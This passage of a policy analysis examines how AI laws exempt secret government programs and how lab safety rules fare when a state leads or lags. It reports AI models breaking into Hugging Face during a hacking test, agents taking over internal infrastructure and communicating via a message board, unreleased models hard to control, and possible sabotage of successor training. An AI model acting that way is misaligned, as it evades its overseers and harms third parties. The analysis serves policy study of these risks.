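The California and New York laws rely on what developers report. Neither law gives officials a right to enter a lab or test a model, though New York's new AI office can write further reporting rules. The state attorneys general can sue for up to $1 million per violation in California, and for up to $3 million in New York after a first violation. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect national security, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

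California also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. That protection would not help much on a secret project, because an employee who gave classified information to a state official who lacks clearance could face federal prosecution.

### Three cases

The three cases in the table differ in who trains the model and who can use it. The table assumes every model took more than 10^26 operations to train. For the AI Act, the agency belongs to an EU member state; for the Council of Europe treaty, to a party to it; for the two state laws, to the United States; and for the Chinese measures, to China.

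| | Agency trains a model for itself | Contractor trains a model for one agency | Agency uses an adapted commercial model for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Not covered | Finished system not covered; model alone unclear | Public version covered; classified system not covered; adapted model alone unclear |
| **Council of Europe treaty** | State may exempt it; defense is outside | State may exempt it; defense is outside | State must address the public version's risks but may exempt the classified one |
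| **California's SB 53** | Almost certainly not covered | Covered, unless the federal contract conflicts; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Lab covered for its own versions, unless the contract conflicts; agency's changes almost certainly not covered |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Not covered | Covered if the model has a link to New York; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Lab covered for versions with a link to New York; agency's changes not covered |
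| **China's 2023 measures** | Not covered | Not covered | Public version covered; classified version not covered |

No law in the table clearly imposes duties on an agency that trains its own model. If such an agency secretly built the world's most capable AI, that AI would be outside all five laws unless the government chose to apply the treaty to itself.

In Europe, the contractor case is the least certain. Suppose a French company trains a large model, sells the weights to a French intelligence service, and leaves the service to build its own interface. The company has supplied a model commercially for use in the EU, which fits the definition of placing it on the market. But it is doubtful that selling to a single secret customer counts as placing a model on a market, and Article 2(3) may exempt the deal anyway. The company could avoid this doubt by adding the interface itself, because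 it would then be supplying a finished system for security purposes only, which the Act clearly excludes.

American contractors are easier to classify, because a company is a "person" under both state laws. A contractor with a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report, including the release date and intended uses, when it delivered the model, and would probably redact most of it. But if the agency's own staff ran the training on a contractor's chips, it is unclear whether the agency or the contractor "trained" the model. Location could also matter, because the Supreme Court recognized in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) that a federally owned facility is protected from direct state regulation even when a private company runs it, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation.

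The laws on labs reach furthest in the most familiar case, where an agency adapts a commercial model. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that armed forces are already repurposing commercial models. If the lab also makes the classified version, both state laws add the compute from the original training to the compute from the adaptation. A model adapted with a few days of extra training therefore still counts as a frontier model, and the lab must produce a new transparency report if the changes are substantial.

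It is less clear whether a separate contractor that adapts the lab's model is a frontier developer. The original training counts toward the model's total compute, but a frontier developer is someone who "has used" that much compute to train it, and the contractor used only a little. If the agency makes the changes itself, the lab may never learn of them. California requires the lab to report a serious incident only once it discovers one, and it is unlikely to discover one on an agency's closed network.

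### Why lawmakers exempt national security

One reason the EU gives, in an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act (Recital 24), is that its founding treaties leave national security to the member states alone. American states face a similar limit because they have little power over federal agencies. These limits explain why the EU and California went no further, but national parliaments and the US Congress do not face them and could regulate their own agencies.

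The EU may also have been free to regulate security uses of AI, which it exempted. Constantino and van der Linden infer this from *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the EU's highest court ruled that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. But that case concerned telecom companies that stored data for governments, so it supports rules on contractors more strongly than rules on the agencies themselves.

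Secrecy is another reason. Constantino and van der Linden quote the recital's reference to the "operational needs" of national security work. An intelligence agency that published a safety plan would tell rivals what its model could do. That is a good reason not to publish the plan, but the agency could still write one and show it to an inspector with a security clearance.

*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also treats other law as more suitable, namely public international law for military AI and national rules for intelligence work. In the Netherlands, the 2017 intelligence act requires the secret service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, which resembles what the AI Act requires of companies. Constantino and van der Linden accept that this may be enough for the Dutch, but they doubt that every member state is as careful.

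International law covers less of the problem. The Geneva Conventions regulate how armed forces treat wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians. Tribunals usually punish violations years later, if at all. The conventions have no rules on protecting model weights from theft or testing whether a model will evade control. A state that secretly trained the world's strongest model could follow them and still take none of the precautions California expects of a lab.

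Critics object that these exemptions cover the most serious uses, such as choosing targets and watching citizens. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an intelligence tool that flags the wrong person, who is then put under surveillance and taken to court for a crime they did not commit. They add that countries use "national security" to cover different bodies, sometimes including police intelligence units. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, also warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A government could therefore exempt ordinary police work from the law by calling it national security.

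The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed a narrower approach while governments were still negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty. ECNL (2023) noted that existing human rights treaties let states restrict some rights for national security, but only through clear laws and only as far as necessary and proportionate. A government then has to justify each restriction, which a blanket exemption would not require. ECNL's objection to the breadth of the exemptions is reasonable, and its approach would still let governments keep real secrets.

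Repealing the exemptions would not bring every secret program under these laws. Without Article 2(3), the EU AI Act would cover the systems that agencies use, but an agency that never put its model on the market would still have no general-purpose model duties. If California and New York deleted their references to lawful federal activity, the NSA would still not be a developer under either law. To reach government programs, lawmakers would also have to include public bodies in the definition of a developer and start the duties at training or first use. Only Congress could do that for US federal agencies.

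## Testing each safety rule against a state lead and a state lag

Few AI laws apply to a model that a government agency trains for its own use, so if a state secretly had the most advanced AI, the rules on labs would cover only the second-best. Some of those rules would still be nearly as useful as before, but others would be much less so.

Whether a state lead weakens a rule depends on how the rule reduces risk. Some rules prevent harm from a lab's own model. Stopping that model from helping a customer make a dangerous virus protects people whether or not a secret program has something stronger. Other rules give early warning of what AI can do, so governments and companies have time to prepare. If a state has had the same ability for a year, the warning comes a year late, and people who rely on it will think they have more time than they do.

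Even if a state secretly has an ability first, tests of lab models still help defenders judge when ordinary attackers might gain it, because criminals can't normally use a secret government model. But those tests no longer show what the most capable state can do.

### Six rules in three situations

Most rules both prevent harm and give warning, in different proportions.

| Rule | How it reduces risk | State lag | Own state leads | Rival leads |
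|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute thresholds** | Decide which developers owe the other duties | Cover most of the strongest models | Cover the second-best models | Cover the second-best models, and may be set too high |
| **Pre-release tests** | Find dangers a lab can fix; show what AI can do | Both work, but often late | Fixes still work; an agency may already know the rest | Fixes still work; warning comes after the threat |
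| **Published safety plans** | Commit a lab to precautions in advance | Full value | Nearly full value | Nearly full value while the lead stays hidden |
| **Incident reporting** | Lets others respond to a failure and avoid repeating it | Full value | Misses the earliest failures, which happen in secret | Misses the earliest failures, but may reveal an attack |
| **Security of model weights** | Keeps models from thieves | Highest value | High, but the agency's weights are a better prize | Low against the leader, high against everyone else |
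| **Limits on internal deployment** | Restrict what a new model can do inside the lab | Highest value | Still prevent accidents at labs, not at the agency | Still prevent accidents at labs |

A compute threshold is only as useful as the duties it triggers, and a rival's lead could make it miss models it was meant to cover. Suppose the rival got ahead by finding a method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. If the method leaked, a company would need only 10^25 operations to train a model that would once have taken 10^26, and the California and New York laws would not apply. Regulators who had never heard of the method would have no reason to lower the threshold.

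If a state has a hidden lead, pre-release tests lose their value as a warning, but they still work as a safety check. When evaluators find that a model will help people break into networks, the lab can add safeguards before selling it, regardless of who leads. If the evaluators' own government has the lead, its agencies could improve the tests by suggesting what to look for, although each suggestion would reveal a little of what the agencies know.

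The tests themselves can also cause harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability (MINT Lab, 2026). The models reached Hugging Face's production database by combining a previously unknown software flaw with stolen credentials. The incident led to a "kill switch" bill in Congress, but the bill exempts structured testing, so it might not have applied to this one.

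Published safety plans are the least affected by who leads. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the plans of a dozen companies. METR found that the plans typically list the abilities that would require new precautions, the security measures that would protect the model weights, the safeguards against misuse and the conditions for halting a release. These all concern the company's own models. The main exception is a clause that compares a lab with its competitors. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A hidden lead would not trigger such a clause, but labs might ask for similar flexibility if a rival state's lead became public.

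Incident reporting depends more on whether the state leads or lags. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two to 15 days, depending on severity. Quick reports matter because a failure in one lab's model may soon appear in another's.

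OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that several weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's internal infrastructure and set up a message board to communicate. OpenAI noticed but kept training and evaluating the models. It later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If outsiders had heard about the takeover at the time, they might have pressed OpenAI to stop, and other labs could have checked their own agents.

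If an agency had the strongest models, new kinds of failure would probably happen there first, and no law would make the agency report them. The labs would run into the same failures unprepared. A rival's accidents would be just as invisible, but the rival might also attack a lab. If the lab reported a break-in that no known AI could manage, that report would be one of the few clues to a hidden lead. California's law is badly designed for detecting such a lead, because it requires labs to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

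### Why security matters most when states lag

In a state lag, theft is the cheapest way for a rival to catch up. Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya wrote in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers that training a frontier model then cost close to $1 billion and required chips that export controls were meant to keep from China. A thief avoids both problems. They added that stealing a released model only makes the thief a close follower. To reach the front, a rival has to steal a model while the lab is still using it privately.

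Suppose the best Chinese models are 90 days behind the best public American ones, and the American labs' private models are two months ahead of their public ones. Stealing the weights of a public model would then save a Chinese program about three months, and stealing those of a private model would save about five. Testing before release would not reduce the risk from theft much, because a thief can take the model before the test and remove its safeguards afterward, as METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

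The labs' defenses looked weak against this threat in 2025. RAND ranked security from level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to level 5, which could withstand the most capable states. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. Delaney and Acharya judged level 5 too expensive for any single company, partly because isolated networks slow research. They also listed breaches that didn't require much skill. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about the design of its models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

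Anthropic and OpenAI have since strengthened the protection around their most capable models, according to their joint statement of December 5, and Anthropic has mentioned delaying the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) argues that labs should first secure the models they deploy internally, including versions without guardrails and versions deliberately trained to be dangerous. That order seems right in a state lag, since those weights would help a rival most.

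A rival state that already leads has much less reason to steal a lab's weights, though it might still want to learn the lab's methods or sabotage its models. Labs would still need security against criminals and every other state. If the lab's own government leads, a foreign spy could target either the agency's model or the lab's, and may settle for the lab's weaker model if it is easier to steal. If security requirements apply only to labs, the agency would decide for itself how to protect its more valuable weights.

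Attempted theft is also evidence about who leads. A state that keeps trying to steal American weights probably doesn't have anything better. The evidence is not strong, because a leading state might also steal weights to check on its competitors or to make others think it was behind.

### The best models that nobody outside can use

Supporters of lab-centered governance can claim that governing the labs covers all frontier models. In a state lag, labs train all the strongest models, including the ones that agencies borrow, so a duty on the lab applies to each model from the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) strengthens this claim because its duties fall on the company and would cover whatever it builds. They think that perhaps the chief task of frontier regulation for now is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. The US government's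 dependence on the companies also supports the claim. Just Security describes the government as needing, and being exposed to, a lab it is openly at odds with.

The claim is right about who builds the strongest models, but it is weaker on what outsiders can learn about them, because the strongest models are usually not on sale. Acharya and Delaney wrote in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025) that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them. These systems may be significantly ahead of public ones in hacking, biotechnology and AI research. According to the AI Frontiers essay, the gap could widen because a company whose model speeds up its own research has a strong reason not to sell that model to competitors, and may never release some of its best systems.

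Acharya and Delaney gave no single figure for the gap, and the known cases vary widely:

- OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*
- OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.
- GPT-5 had at least three weeks of outside testing before its release in August 2025, but may have been in use inside OpenAI for longer.
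- Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the wait before public release had become shorter since GPT-4. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The think tank is close to the Trump administration and wants the government to get earlier access, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap, but two months is believable given the six weeks for Mythos Preview. The same lead in time also means a larger gap in capability when AI is advancing quickly, so a shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap.

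A model can stay private permanently and still be only slightly better than the one on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which it used heavily for coding and generating data and had no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller improvement than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

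By late November the gap was apparently larger. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, which researchers had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but the companies had already shown some of the models' abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

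Keeping a model private would stop customers from misusing it, but would not stop other harm. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Delaney and colleagues divide the remaining danger into models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse or steal them. A company's staff often have "helpful-only" versions, which comply with almost any request. Its models may also have access to the code and computers used to train their successors, and a model that secretly sabotaged that training could pass its faults on to them.

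Even the companies are finding it harder to measure these models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It also reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

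### Rules that start too late

When a company keeps its most capable model secret, many rules on labs work as they would if some other organization were secretly ahead. Evaluators test the second-best model, and the public learns about an ability after it has been in use for weeks. But here a legislature can fix the problem by changing the date on which the duties begin, because it already regulates the company that built the model.

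American policy in 2026 did little to cover AI models between the end of training and release. The America First Policy Institute notes that the June executive order sets up reviews only for models that a company plans to release, although it also lets officials discuss models still in development. June's export controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name, so a foreign employee who lost access to Mythos 5 could in principle have kept working with its successor, which reportedly finished training later that month. The government also knows little about Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

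The government's testing framework may make this worse, because companies share a model only when it is nearly ready for release, and once they do, their employees can barely use it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies might respond by running earlier versions internally, which would be less safe than the finished model. *A secret AI framework won't work* calls this "exactly backwards", which is fair if the greatest risk comes from models used inside the company.

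California and New York require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in how the main laws and bills treat such use. First, it is often unclear when the duties begin. In both states, for example, a developer must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Second, companies can change an internal model continuously, while the laws expect assessments at fixed points. Third, regulators cannot find out for themselves which models exist, because both states ask for summaries of the risks without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check.

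Those summaries are normally due every three months, which is not often enough to give much warning. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks, so a lab could start using a similar model just after sending one summary and announce it before the next was due. Officials would then learn about the model when the public did.

Other industries have stricter rules. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans to regulators before they test a drug on people. Delaney and colleagues propose a milder rule for AI, under which a developer would write a risk report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The developer would argue in the report that this use was safe, and would put details that might help a malicious employee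 in a confidential annex for regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would focus disclosure on "privileged tasks", such as generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. This focus is sensible because mistakes in those tasks can spread to later models.

A report can warn people, but only a limit on what the model may do prevents harm directly. Anthropic introduced such a limit with Mythos Preview, which had to pass a 24-hour review for signs of misaligned behavior before staff could use it widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In a state lag, a company that reviews its model at that point can check the world's strongest AI before it gets broad permissions, whereas a test just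 before release comes too late to do so. But a day is very short, and Anthropic was checking its own work.

The America First Policy Institute suggests that companies disclose a model to the government as soon as it matches or exceeds the best they have, whatever its stage of development. It offers a voluntary version, a mandatory one and a lighter one that would require only regular reports. All three would give officials earlier warning. But the first two would also give the NSA access to the labs' best private models, which would increase the state's advantage over the public unless Congress limited what the agency could do with them.

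Rules that delay public release also have a drawback. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react in time. A lab that must wait three months before selling a model can use it privately during that time, perhaps to build the next one. A delay therefore does more good if the lab gives defenders early access and the rules also limit internal use.

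### Who learns of a dangerous ability, and when

The release of Mythos Preview is an example of what happens when a dangerous ability appears first in a lab. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them without human help. If a secret American program had developed the same ability on the same day, far fewer people would have known about it.

| Time since first use | A lab gets there first (Mythos Preview, 2026) | An agency gets there first (hypothetical) |
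|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (February 24) | Anthropic's staff | The agency's own team |
| Before or around week 6 | Senior US officials, in company briefings | A few officials with the right clearances |
| Week 6 (April 7) | About 50 partner organizations and the public | Nobody else |
| Week 14 (June 2) | About 150 more organizations join | Perhaps some software makers, who learn of particular flaws |
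| Later | Other labs and hostile states develop similar models | The public, after a leak, an attack or a lab's own discovery |

Anthropic's staff knew about the ability six weeks before the public did. The company then gave the model to defenders without putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws by early June. Those eight weeks of searching gave defenders a head start on attackers with similar models, although fixing a flaw on every affected machine takes longer than finding it. According to Defense One, people at US intelligence agencies were hoping in April to use AI in the same way to secure their own code and networks. They were apparently reacting to Anthropic's news at the same time as everyone else.

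The rules on labs could help at several points in this sequence. A limit on internal deployment could apply from the first day, and the company would need good security to protect the weights from then on. A safety plan would commit the company to stronger safeguards once it recognized the ability, and a pre-release test could confirm that the safeguards worked. In this case Anthropic chose to hold the model back and warn people. A company that said nothing could have kept the ability to itself for much longer.

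The cryptographic discoveries later in 2026 show that a discovery can stay largely hidden from the public even when labs make it first. Anthropic had published its July attacks, which affected no systems in use, but the public heard nothing specific about the later, more serious weaknesses until December 2. For most companies and foreign governments, the time between discovery and warning was much like a hidden state lead in code-breaking, even though labs had made the discovery.

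Now suppose an American agency gets the ability first and a lab catches up nine months later. During those nine months, evaluators at CAISI and AISI test the labs' models and correctly find that the models lack it. Companies take this as a reason to put off expensive repairs. The agency may tell software makers about some of the flaws it finds, since the US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying. But a company warned about one flaw won't learn that a machine can now find thousands.

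The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a valuable flaw in Windows, for more than five years while keeping the flaw secret. The public learned about the flaw because the agency lost control of the tool. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, only after it learned that the tool might have been stolen. Microsoft issued a fix in March, and hackers published the tool in April. In May, North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, according to the US and British governments. The attack disrupted British hospitals and hit computers in about 150 countries.

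When the lab catches up in month nine, its pre-release tests find the ability, and the evaluators mistakenly announce it as new. The safeguards they recommend still keep the ability from the lab's customers, many of whom could never have obtained the agency's model. Preventing misuse by those customers is as useful as it would have been without the agency's lead, but the warning is nine months late for anyone who was trying to defend against a state.

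If a rival's agency develops this ability first, even the American government may not know. Defenders would find out from an attack, if they noticed it, or when a lab independently developed the same ability. If the lab then gave its model to the companies that maintain important software, as Anthropic did in April, some of the flaws they fixed would be ones the rival was secretly using. The rival would lose those routes into other countries' networks, even though nobody outside its program had known about the lead.

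## Judging the claim that secret foreign programs make regulating labs pointless

Some people think that a secret foreign program would make rules on labs useless, or even dangerous. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival state has a secret AI program, or will have one.
2. That program will not restrain itself.
3. Rules at home slow down the labs at home.
4. The rules therefore achieve nothing, or they help the rival win.

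Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears a simpler version of this argument in conversations about AI safety, which is that America cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people in the industry use it to defend American strategy just after admitting they are not China experts.

### Who makes the argument

President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are the claim's most powerful proponents. In November 2025 Trump warned that overregulation by individual states would let China win (International Business Times UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, 2025). Bessent, who has a leading role in the administration's AI policy, said in a June 2026 speech that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).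 He ranked it above safety and unemployment, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词*, 2026). By September he was saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Investors have put money behind the same view. Leading the Future, a political fund that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start in 2025, promised to oppose policies it thought would let China take the lead in AI.

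People who build the models reason similarly about their competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to end his career, but writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies would build the same thing anyway. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

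None of the proponents mentions a secret program in these remarks. They mean China in general, or companies whose models anyone can test. Secrecy makes their argument harder to refute, because nobody can show that a hidden rival is slow or careful.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-documented decision based on this kind of reasoning. Its voluntary safety policy, first published in September 2023, had implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. The company dropped that promise on February 24, 2026.

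Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which everyone would be safer if all developers were careful, but a developer that is careful alone falls behind. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

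In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that it was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

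In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He also describes a harmful effect of the old policy inside Anthropic. Because declaring a model dangerous could have forced the company to pause, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it wasn't dangerous, although he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions.

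Secret state programs are not among these reasons. Anthropic worries about competition from other AI developers, and it mentions foreign states mainly as actors that might steal or misuse its models.

Anthropic also did not conclude that regulation is pointless. It wrote that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant frontier developers, with countries harmonizing their rules. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave safety to the companies. A private promise puts a company at a disadvantage against competitors who haven't made it, which is a reason for a law that binds every competitor in the country. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, by its own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Later in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive signed a statement, which Clark reproduces, asking the US government to back an international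 effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier".

The promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception, though many outsiders believe the company broke its word, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

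Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. A possible secret state program could weaken this promise, because nobody can have clear evidence about a program that is successfully hidden. If the company counted states as competitors, it might never have to wait.

### Whether China will restrain itself

The first premise, that a rival has a secret program, is very likely true of China, but China is much less likely to have one that is ahead of the labs. The second premise is about intentions, which Chinese officials have discussed a good deal.

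Before November, Chinese officials took the dangers seriously but refused to slow down. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, 钟言 (2026) described loss of control as a real risk in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi. The commentary blamed the American preference for market forces over safety and said that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China was also turning down American calls to slow down at the time. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that the government dismissed talk of extinction as "fearmongering" and worried more that people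 would use AI to tear society apart.

On November 16, Qiushi published a stronger warning. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that it may be only the journal's own view.

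The Qiushi author also complained that "certain countries" had imposed round after round of export controls, and blamed such behavior for falling trust between the major powers and for the lack of progress on controlling military AI and assessing risks jointly. American negotiators could read the complaint as a hint of what China wants in return for cooperation.

Xi Jinping and Trump met in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should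 always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little.

Before the summit, Bessent had described a new dialogue in which the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

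*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), published on Qiushi's website on November 27, calls for firm safety limits, AI that always stays under human control, and each country's freedom to choose its own form of regulation. It proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not propose slowing AI development or offer inspections.

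These statements are almost useless as evidence about a secret program, because a Chinese government with a hidden lead would have as much reason to publish them as one without. Outsiders also could not tell whether a secret military program was keeping humans involved in its decisions.

The statements are better evidence about motives. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a selfish reason to be careful with it, even without an agreement. But fear doesn't necessarily make anyone slow down, since American lab leaders express the same fear and continue to build. The evidence therefore supports the claim that China will not slow down on its own, but not that it will take no precautions.

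Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If each government takes the other's refusal as proof that restraint is futile, they will be right that the other won't restrain itself, but they won't have tested whether a joint arrangement was possible.

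### How much rules slow the labs

The premise that rules slow labs down is true of some rules and nearly false of others. Anthropic has experienced both kinds. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological weapons and stronger protection for model weights. Karnofsky recalls that many parts of the company had to work on the filters, building them into products, updating them and handling complaints from customers blocked by mistake. Even so, Anthropic said it had managed all this alone and "at reasonable costs", and it remained one of the leading labs.

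Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to achieve security against the best-equipped states within about two years, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

Most current legal duties slow research relatively little. A company can write a safety plan or report an incident while it trains its next model. Even a 30-day federal review before release delays sales more than research, because the lab can work on the next model during the review. Limits on data centers are more likely to slow research, since they reduce the compute available for it. American state lawmakers were introducing such limits at a record pace in 2026, and Trump directed many of his warnings about China at supporters of those limits. A good argument against restricting data centers may therefore not justify opposing safety plan requirements.

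### Pointless or harmful

The conclusion combines two complaints about regulation. Regulation is pointless if it has no benefit, and harmful if the damage from a lost race outweighs its benefit.

It is hard to defend both the claim that regulating domestic labs is pointless and the claim that it would lose the race. Regulation can lose the race only if those labs are close enough to the front for a delay to matter. In that case, their models are among the most powerful in the world, and making them safer is clearly worth something. If a secret foreign program is so far ahead that the labs no longer matter, the race is already lost and regulation cannot be the cause.

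The claim that regulating labs is pointless is also wrong, because rules that prevent harm from a lab's own models work no matter who leads in AI. The claim that regulating labs does harm is more serious, and a simple calculation can test it.

### The break-even rule

Regulation pays if

*r* > *q* × *h*

where *r* is the risk the rules remove, *q* is the added chance that the rival gets there first because of them, and *h* is the extra harm if it does. Here "getting there first" means building AI so capable that the other side cannot easily recover.

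Suppose the rules lower the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and a catastrophe is 30 points more likely if the rival gets there first. If the rules raise the rival's chance of getting there first by 10 points, they add 3 points of risk (a tenth of 30), which cancels the benefit. If they raise it by only 2 points, they add 0.6 points of risk and are well worth having. If they raise it by 20 points, they add 6 points of risk, twice what they remove.

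People who accept this formula can still disagree about *h*. Bessent's remarks imply that it is enormous. If it were 90 points, the rules would do more harm than good once they raised the rival's chance by more than about 3 points. Sheehan told Thompson that the race dynamic is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". He says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that it could neutralize American nuclear forces. If *h* were only 10 points, the rules would not do more harm than good unless they raised the rival's chance by more than 30 points.

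The harm *h* must also be the extra harm done if a rival wins, compared with one's own side winning. Mark Beall told a House committee that the race is "humanity against time and our own creation", and that superintelligence could cause an existential crisis if any nation built it in today's conditions (Beall, 2025). He thought a hostile nation would be particularly dangerous, so *h* is not zero on his view. But the more dangerous it is for one's own labs to win, the smaller *h* is, and the weaker the case for racing.

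### When the race is close

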